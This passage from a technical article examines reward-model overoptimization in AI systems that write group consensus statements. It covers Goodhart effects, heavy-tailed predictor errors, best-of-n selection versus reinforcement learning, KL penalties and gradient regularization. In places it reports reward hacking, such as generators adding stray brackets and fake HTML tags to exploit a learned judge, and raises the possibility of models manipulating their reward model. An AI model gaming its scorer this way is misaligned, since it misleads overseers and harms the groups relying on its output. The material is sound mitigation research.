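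In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the case "benign" when the predictor becomes less informative among the top-scoring options but the true goal still improves. In the group of five, the correlation between predicted and actual approval falls from 0.77 over all drafts to 0.42 among the top sixteenth and 0.30 among the top thousandth.

The error may also depend on the goal. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the fraction becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. This is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error. It can be negative only if $c$ is below $-a$, in which case the predictor ranks drafts backwards from the start, and an ordinary accuracy test would expose that. So when the goal and the error are jointly normal, actual approval never rises first and falls later.

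**Heavy tails.** The result changes if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Take two drafts with actual approval of 1 and 0. To reach a score of 4, the better draft needs an error of at least 3 and the other an error of at least 4. The table shows how many times likelier the better draft is to reach each score:

| Score to reach | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
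|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 11 | about 40,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

(The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and a power-law error exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z^3$.)

If the errors in predicted approval are normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a better draft. If they follow a power law, extremely high scores are weak evidence, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error, and an average draft is nearly as likely to have one as a good draft. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a goal that ranges from 0 to 1 in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Under exponential errors, the goal levelled off as optimization increased. Under power-law errors, it rose, then fell sharply to the level expected without any optimization. By their rough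 rule for power-law errors, selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, or about the best of seven, is risky even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal's, selecting for ever higher scores returns the goal to its starting average. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal keeps rising. Whether the error's tail is heavy or light also matters for KL penalties.

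A few very large errors in predicted approval are enough to make the highest-scoring statement overrated, and a small test can miss them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers a predictor whose errors are normal except on a small share $\pi$ of drafts. These exceptional errors lower the winner's expected approval by at most $\delta$ as long as the number of drafts is no more than $N = \delta/(R\pi)$, where $R$ is the range of the approval scale. On a seven-point scale, where $R$ is 6, if one draft in 10,000 has a huge favorable error, the loss stays below 0.1 points for up to 166 drafts. A team that tests best-of-16 with real people will therefore not notice the problem. But a pool of 10,000 drafts has a 63% chance of containing at least one draft with such an error, which then wins regardless of its merits.

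Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see whether they had heavy tails. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the other model's scores for random strings of tokens. The first model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. These results are mildly reassuring, but both models are meant to score general chatbot answers rather than consensus statements, a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and a sample of 16,000 will usually miss a one-in-a-million mistake. A team could plot its own endorsement predictor's scores in the same way without collecting any ratings.

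**Errors that depend on the draft's quality.** Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality, and not heavy tails, explains the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. They give a small example in which the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The predictor scores very good and very bad options exactly, but its errors about options within one standard deviation of the average have a standard deviation of 2. High scores then come mostly from middling options. Working the example through, options that score at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, those that score at least 2 average 0.57, and those that score at least 3 average 0.34. (Kwa and colleagues put the eventual limit at 0. The algebra gives 1, the top of the middling band, but either way the best options stop winning.)

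*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that, for questions with right and wrong answers, selection can backfire even with normally distributed scores if the scores of wrong answers vary enough. For consensus statements, this could happen if the predictor is reliable about drafts with a clear position but erratic about mediocre ones.

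Dependent errors can also do more damage than independent ones. If errors are independent and heavy-tailed, choosing the highest-scoring draft may gain nothing, but it leaves people no worse off than a draft picked at random would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest error tails, and stronger optimization makes the true goal fall without limit. Actual approval can't fall below the bottom of a seven-point scale, but the highest-scoring draft could still be less popular than a random one.

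### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Selection on noise is one of four ways in which optimizing a measure can make it a worse guide to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it the regressional effect. It occurs, for example, when two drafts on road safety would be equally popular and a consensus generator picks the one that its predictor happens to overrate by 0.4 points. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning, such as the shrinkage formula, can correct for it.

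An extremal effect occurs when optimization reaches options unlike those on which the measure was accurate. Suppose the training drafts mention between one and four of the members' concerns, and people prefer the drafts that mention more. The predictor learns too simple a rule, that more is always better, and heavy optimization produces a statement with twelve concerns that reads like a list. People can also respond differently to statements outside the range of the training drafts. A 400-word statement might get high predicted approval from a model that processes all of it but low ratings from people who have only a minute and skim.

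Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal effects for the fall in their gold scores, though they did not isolate the cause experimentally. Their explanation fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion, since a predictor that fails on unfamiliar text will make errors related to what is wrong with that text. Reinforcement learning carries more of this risk than best-of-16 because it can move much further from the reference model.

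Causal effects arise when someone changes a feature that is correlated with approval but doesn't cause it. For example, a generator may write "we all agree" mostly for groups whose members already agree, and those groups will rate the statement highly because of that agreement. The predictor then learns to give higher scores to statements containing the phrase. Training the generator to use it everywhere would raise predicted approval without bringing a divided group closer together. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "causal" for interventions like this. They would classify the same mistake as regressional or extremal if a system only selected drafts that happened to contain the phrase.

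In adversarial overoptimization, someone with other goals manipulates the predicted approval scores. A member who would accept a partial smoking ban might write that only a total ban will do, so that the predictor gives every compromise a lower score. Attackers can also plant text meant to sway the outcome. Gao and colleagues also consider whether the optimized model itself could manipulate the reward model. In 2022 they judged their models too weak to do this, but thought it plausible that later systems could.

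### When the least satisfied member decides

The derivation for groups assumed that the system averages its predictions. If it instead maximizes the lowest predicted approval, it exploits different errors. The four participants who rated statements on smoking in the home show how:

| | A: no ban | B: ban if children are present |
|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 4, 6, 2, 4 |
| Lowest | 3 | 2 |
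| Average | 5.5 | 4 |

Participant 3 wanted smoking banned everywhere, so a predictor might reasonably predict that he would prefer B and rate it 4, when he actually rated it 2. If all its other predictions are correct, B's predicted average rises only to 4.5, and A still wins on the average. But B's lowest predicted rating is now 4, so the minimum rule, which is meant to protect the least satisfied member, selects B even though participant 3 likes it less than A.

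Averaging across members reduces the effect of individual errors, but when one member is clearly the least satisfied, the minimum includes that member's full error. With the variances from the worked example, and assuming that this member's approval also has a variance of 1, the fraction of the predicted advantage that is real drops from 0.59 to 0.40. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then has a predicted minimum 2.79 above the average draft's, but its actual minimum is only 1.12 above. Neither score reduces shared errors, because overrating a draft by half a point for everyone raises its average and its minimum equally.

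Scoring a draft by its lowest predicted approval favors drafts for which the predictor overestimates the strongest opponents' approval. It also rejects good drafts because a single prediction is too low, and this problem grows with the size of the group. If 500 people are all equally satisfied, the lowest prediction will typically be too low by about three standard deviations of the error in individual predictions. The rule also gives more influence to people who exaggerate their opposition. The choice of formula made no reliable difference in Bakker and colleagues' tests, so these problems may be minor in small groups and under light optimization.

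## Choosing how hard to optimize: best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

A team with a trained endorsement predictor has to decide how hard to optimize against it. In best-of-n selection this means choosing the number of drafts, and in reinforcement learning it mostly means choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues measured both methods on answers to general instructions, and much later research builds on their curves. Nobody appears to have published a similar curve showing how people's ratings of consensus statements change as the number of drafts grows. The closest human evidence comes from two systems, one tested with 16 drafts and the other with 100.

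### How far selection moves the generator

Imagine ranking every draft that the reference model might write for a question by predicted approval. Let $u$ be the share of drafts that rank below a given draft, so a median draft has $u = 0.5$ and the best drafts have $u$ close to 1. A random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the best of $n$ drafts has the probability density $nu^{n-1}$. With sixteen drafts, selection makes the very best drafts 16 times as probable as before and a median draft about 2,000 times less probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected drafts:

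$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | How often the predictor scores the winner above a new draft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last column is $n/(n+1)$, because a new draft has one chance in $n+1$ of beating all the others.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound, as is $n/(n+1)$. Their counterexample to exactness is a model with only two possible outputs, both equally likely. Drawing more samples can at most double the better output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

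The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With sixteen drafts and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Any particular statement of several sentences usually has a probability far below one in a million, so the formula should be accurate for consensus statements unless the generator is so repetitive that the same draft appears twice in a batch.

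If half of a generator's drafts on smoking support a ban and half oppose it, selection can change the balance between the two positions by at most 0.69 nats, as in the two-output example. Any further divergence comes from choosing among versions of the same position. A larger pool may therefore mostly add drafts that differ in wording and detail. Comparisons between such drafts are often the close ones that Bakker and colleagues left out of their predictor's training data.

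### The founding experiment

Tracing a full curve takes far more human judgments than a research team can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each small model and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence increased.

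With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these two curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the improvement over the reference model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both values differ between methods. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so overoptimization reduced the gold score less. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

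The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. This gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Take the invented values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 drafts:

| Drafts | Improvement | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 16 | 0.72 | 90% |
| 64 | 0.79 | 99% |
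| 147 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 0.53 | 66% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a team doesn't need to find the exact best number of drafts. Stopping at half the optimal $d$, which is a quarter of the optimal KL divergence, still gives 75% of the maximum improvement for any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In this example, that takes only six drafts. Exceeding the optimal $d$ by the same amount would also give 75%, but it would take about 22,000 drafts and produce a much larger approval gap. Too few drafts are therefore better than too many when the coefficients are unknown.

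A team can estimate its own curve without running a separate test for each number of drafts. Gao and colleagues generated one large pool and used a formula from earlier OpenAI research to calculate the expected result for every smaller pool. If people rate all sixteen drafts in a pool, the same formula estimates the actual approval of the best of four. It weights each draft's rating by the probability that the draft would have the highest predicted score in a random sample of four, which is 25% for the top-scoring draft, 20% for the second and 16% for the third. One group's ratings of sixteen drafts therefore give an estimate for every $n$ from 1 to 16, although a reliable curve needs many groups.

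Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped all of them, and the larger models generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it. Bakker and colleagues' 10,434 pairs are well above the threshold, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. Up to fifteen of their pairs came from one person's ratings of the same six drafts, and people's ratings are inconsistent, unlike the gold model's labels.

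The size of the generator made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was nearly the same. This evidence covers only two sizes, but it suggests that a team switching to a larger generator does not need to reduce the number of drafts.

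These experiments can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller ones. All were GPT-3 models, so they probably share some errors, and real people's approval could peak earlier than the gold score did.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to start overoptimizing. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the already changed generator, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

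The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. Best-of-n would need more than a billion drafts to reach the same divergence, so a KL limit for one method is not a sound basis for setting a limit for the other.

KL divergence measures every change in the output, including changes that don't affect approval. Suppose the reference model begins one statement in twenty with "As a group", and reinforcement learning makes the generator begin every statement that way. This change alone adds about 3 nats, as much as choosing the best of 54 drafts, and members may not care about it. A harmful change can add much less. If the share of statements that ignore the minority's main objection rises from 1% to 10%, the divergence may increase by only 0.14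 nats, which is less than choosing the better of two drafts adds.

Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when compared at equal predicted scores. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between predicted and gold scores, but it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. To compare a selection system with a reinforcement learning system, a team should therefore plot people's ratings against predicted approval, using the same predictor for both. They also found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

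### How the limit depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the training data contain $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed $K$, then

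$$\text{improvement} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies because a generator that stays close to the reference model can't concentrate on the best responses. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the most a system can do is find the best of those $2pM$. Setting $N = 2pM$ in the earlier bound on the best of $N$ normal draws, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, gives the second limit.

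When $K$ is well below $\ln(pM)$, the system doesn't use all the information in its data. Further optimization when $K$ is already well above $\ln(pM)$ brings no real improvement and may exploit the predictor's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL limit grow with $\ln(pM)$.

They tested how the improvement depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and they could not statistically distinguish it from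 the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve. The results clearly show that more data brings diminishing returns, but it is less certain that the relationship includes the square root.

For a consensus generator with 10,000 comparisons, the recommendation depends heavily on how many of them are relevant to a new question:

| Share of comparisons that are relevant | KL limit, $\ln(pM)$ | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.2 nats | about 27,000 |
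| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | about 270 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 nats | about 26 |

Bakker and colleagues sorted their questions into 110 topics. Selection helped even on topics that were absent from the training data, so at least some of what the predictor learned applies across topics. If ratings were useful only for other questions on the same topic, about 1 in 110 comparisons would be relevant and the limit would be roughly 260 drafts.

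Even if every comparison is relevant, 27,000 drafts is an upper limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that 10,000 well-chosen comparisons can support about 5 nats, or 380 drafts, but how much more is possible remains an open question. Their result applies to the best achievable use of the data, so a predictor with a few very large errors could fail much earlier. In their experiments, a language model supplied the preferences, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses without training a generator. They propose testing human preferences and generator training next. Endorsement prediction may also need more data than their task because people disagree, so the predictor has to learn how each opinion relates to each draft.

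Choosing the best of sixteen drafts corresponds to 1.84 nats, which is below all three limits in the table. This suggests that existing consensus systems can still gain from more drafts, although the gains may be small. According to the formula, ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum improvement by only 11% if all of them are relevant, or by 20% if one in a hundred is.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

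Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It uses the same kind of loss as an endorsement predictor, but replaces the predictor's score with the logarithm of how much more probable the text has become since training began:

$$L = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(s_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w)} - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(s_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l)}\right)$$

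Training makes the preferred text $s_w$ more probable relative to the rejected text $s_l$. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the generator move further from the reference model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs even without a predictor to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven settings of $\lambda$ for each, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the resulting summaries were better than those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

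When $\lambda$ allowed a large divergence, the models performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less affected, especially with IPO. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of a model's implied scores in predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. A team that watched only this accuracy during training could therefore miss the decline.

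Results from summaries judged by GPT-4 may not carry over to consensus statements, because GPT-4's judgments can differ from people's and a summary has to satisfy only one reader. Direct training also requires a single preferred draft in each training pair, so the team has to decide how to combine the members' ratings before training starts. Switching later from the average rating to the minimum would mean training the generator again.

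### What selection gained with real people

Bakker and colleagues ran the cleanest human test of optimization in a consensus generator, comparing the best of sixteen drafts with a single draft from the same fine-tuned generator. Participants agreed more with the selected statements (coefficient 0.12, standard error 0.047, p = 0.011). The coefficient comes from a logistic regression for ordered ratings, so it means that the odds of a rating at or above any given level were about 13% higher, not that ratings rose by 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. For example, if 50% of the ratings for unselected drafts were "agree" or better, about 53% of the ratings for selected drafts would be.

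On topics absent from the training data, the coefficient was 0.26, which would raise the same 50% to about 56%. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that selection works better on new topics, but it evidently still works on them.

Fine-tuning gained more than selection by this measure, with a coefficient of 0.40 on familiar topics compared with giving the original model a few examples in its prompt. But on divisive questions, only selection by the predictor increased unanimous support. The fine-tuned model won unanimous support in 31.9% of rounds without selection and 40.8% with it. The original model did so in 31.6% of rounds with examples in its prompt and 33.8% without. Fine-tuning therefore made statements more popular on average without winning unanimous support more often. The 95% confidence intervals for 40.8% and 31.9% overlap slightly, so the size of the increase from selection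 is uncertain.

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between choosing statements by the average, the product or the minimum of the members' predicted scores. They compared each pair of formulas on all three measures, using people's actual ratings, and no formula had the expected advantage on its own measure. In the only difference distinguishable from chance, statements chosen by the average had a higher lowest rating than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of what was expected. This would make sense if the minimum rule often acts on a single wrong prediction. But with nine comparisons, at least one such result could easily occur by luck, so this is weak evidence for that explanation.

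*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) tested selection from a larger pool on a related task. On the social network X, users can write Community Notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, and most proposed notes are never displayed. For each post, GPT-4o-mini combined the existing notes into 100 candidate "Supernotes". A model trained on 2.1 million past ratings then predicted how a random sample of users would rate each candidate, and the Community Notes algorithm combined these predictions into a score. The system removed candidates that were biased, speculative or too long, or that contained invalid links, and chose the highest-scoring candidate from the rest.

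Participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. This figure combines the benefits of AI writing and selection. To separate them, the researchers asked 20 people to compare Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for 40 posts. They preferred the Supernote in 61.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 66%). When both texts drew on the same existing notes, the figure was 59.1%. Some of this advantage may come from the filters, since the random candidates did not necessarily pass them.

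A predictor choosing the best of 100 drafts would score its choice above a new draft about 99% of the time. People preferred the choice only 61.5% of the time, partly because they differ in taste and many candidates were probably similar. Bakker and colleagues found an effect of about the same size, which they liken to a 59.4% win rate in another of their experiments. The invented group of five in the earlier worked example would have preferred the best of sixteen about 86% of the time, so real selection seems to help much less than in that example. Either predictors are less accurate when choosing among drafts from one generator, or people's liking for those drafts varies less.

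The Supernotes experiment also provides a rare measurement of something like an approval gap. De and colleagues included only posts for which their model gave the Supernote a score above 0.4, Community Notes' threshold for a helpful note. Based on participants' ratings, the Community Notes algorithm gave the Supernotes an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes. The Supernotes thus scored higher than the best existing notes but lower than predicted, as one would expect when a system keeps only its highest predictions. The size of the gap is less informative, because each Supernote received only about five ratings, the raters were paid participants who had not chosen which notes to rate, and the algorithm may score notes differently when it has so few ratings.

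The number of candidates also understates how much the researchers optimized against their model. They chose the prompt for GPT-4o-mini partly based on which version produced the highest predicted scores. Any choice a team makes by looking at predicted approval, such as which prompt, model or training run to use, adds to the optimization but isn't counted in $n$.

### Selection at use time or reinforcement learning

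Selection has several advantages over reinforcement learning for writing group statements. It returns only drafts that the reference model could plausibly have written, and an operator can reduce $n$ immediately if people's ratings start to fall. The drafts and their scores also remain available, so members can ask to see what the system rejected. Reinforcement learning changes the generator for every future group, and undoing the change requires restoring an earlier version.

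The main disadvantage of selection is that it repeats the full computation for every question. With 1,000 drafts, a group of five requires 5,000 predictions and a group of 500 requires half a million. Bakker and colleagues' participants already waited between 20 seconds and two minutes while the system prepared its statements. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation during training, but afterwards the generator needs to write only one draft per question.

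Selection is also unlikely to help when good drafts are very rare. If one draft in a thousand would satisfy a divided group, a pool of sixteen has a 1.6% chance of containing one. Reinforcement learning can make such drafts common if the predictor scores them highly. This is the best argument for using it, and it is consistent with the higher peak that Gao and colleagues observed. But a predictor has usually been trained on few examples of rare drafts, so its scores for them are less reliable.

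A compromise, called distillation, is to train the generator to imitate the winners of best-of-n. The generator then writes statements of similar quality in one attempt, and the divergence stays close to the formula's value if the imitation is accurate. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n outputs in this way to fine-tune its Llama 2 model. Repeating the process can increase optimization faster than a team may realize, because each step looks like the same light selection. If a generator perfectly imitates the best of sixteen and the system then chooses the best of sixteen of that generator's drafts, the result is equivalent to the best of 256 from the original model, and the divergence rises from 1.84 to 4.55 nats.

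For most teams, the best starting point is to generate 16 drafts and select the one with the highest predicted approval, increasing to 64 drafts if real groups rate the resulting statements higher. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when a service handles so many questions that repeated drafting is too expensive, or when people dislike nearly everything the reference model writes. Even then, the team should first try better prompts or fine-tuning on statements that people rated highly for quality. If it uses reinforcement learning, it should save versions of the generator throughout training and ask people to rate statements from each, because the version with the highest predicted approval will often come after the one people like best.

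## Limiting drift: KL penalties, ensembles and cautious scoring

Reinforcement learning can move a generator far from the reference model, toward statements unlike those the endorsement predictor was trained on. Developers can penalize this drift, or they can lower the scores of statements for which the predictions are uncertain. The two consensus systems tested on people relied on fine-tuning and selection, so the experiments in this section used other language models, trained to follow instructions, summarize posts or solve math problems.

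### The penalized objective

With a KL penalty, training maximizes expected predicted approval minus a charge for divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[r(s)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(s)$ is the group's predicted approval of statement $s$, and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of KL divergence (unrelated to the $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' curves). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually scores the finished text, while the penalty accumulates over its tokens, the words or parts of words a language model writes one at a time.

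The best generator under this objective has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(s) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

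The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model with every statement reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference model can write only three statements for a group. The predictor is right about the first, nearly right about the second and badly wrong about the third:

| | Predicted approval | Actual approval | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
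|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compromise | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70% | 54% | 8% |
| Detailed compromise | 5.6 | 5.5 | 28% | 40% | 34% |
| Overrated statement | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2% | 6% | 59% |
| Average predicted approval | | | 5.20 | 5.32 | 6.02 |
| Average actual approval | | | 5.13 | 5.16 | 4.81 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.07 | 1.88 |

At β = 1 the generator improves slightly, but at β = 0.25 it mostly writes the overrated statement, and actual approval falls below its starting point. This happens without extreme drift, since the divergence is 1.88 nats, about what the formula gives for choosing the best of sixteen drafts.

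*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, derives that training multiplies the reference model's odds between two outputs by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their scores. The overrated statement scores 1.4 points above the plain compromise, which multiplies its odds over the compromise by 4 at β = 1 and by 270 at β = 0.25. Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, but doubling them has the same effect as halving β. Because an endorsement predictor's raw scores have no fixed scale, a team can't copy a value of β from another project.

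*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, so the generator can't collapse onto a few texts. This guarantee is weak because a probability of one in a billion satisfies it. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't represent the optimum exactly, and that with a small β it then tends toward a highly concentrated distribution with little of the original variety.

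### Conflicting evidence on the penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a setting where the generator and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score settle sooner, so they compare it to early stopping. It also raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between predicted and gold scores. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already discourages large steps away from the generator's own recent versions, and they don't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

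*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this lowered the final gold score. The result is compatible with the penalty acting like early stopping. A strong penalty keeps the generator from reaching the region where the gold score falls, but it also keeps the generator from reaching the highest gold score.

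A newer comparison is harder to square with Gao and colleagues' result. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for training and also judged how often the trained models' answers beat the reference answers in the dataset:

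| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added four to nine percentage points even though all these runs used early stopping, so in this setting it had an effect that early stopping did not. Part of the disagreement with the 2022 results may be due to the different models and algorithms, and to Ackermann and colleagues' search for the best penalty strength at each model size.

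Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current generator. On a separate summarization task with a gold reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1% but made no real difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to Ackermann and colleagues' analysis, the optimum after several rounds equals the optimum of one round with β divided by the number of rounds, so four rounds at β = 0.2 allow as much drift as one round at 0.05. In their experiments, however, lowering β did not match the results of resetting, so the path training takes seems to matter too.

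Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and instead penalizes the generator according to how steeply its expected score changes when its parameters change slightly. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. The reasoning is that if two similar texts get very different scores, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one of them. For consensus statements, "similar" has to mean similar in content, because inserting a single "not" should change approval a great deal. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that training may also settle where the scores are flat but wrong. For example, a predictor that overrates every conciliatory statement by half a point creates no narrow peak for the method to avoid.

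Their math experiments suggest that a KL penalty helps when a learned model judges the answers but can lower accuracy when a fixed rule checks them. With a fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. With a small language model as judge, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator trained without regularization fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In runs with such a judge, unregularized generators exploited its errors by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. An endorsement predictor is also a fallible learned judge, so the results with the language model judge are more relevant here.

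This helps explain why some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent large training runs have succeeded without it, but the paper's examples come from training models to reason, in one case with rule-based rewards. It also calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty delayed the collapse of a math model but gave significantly lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

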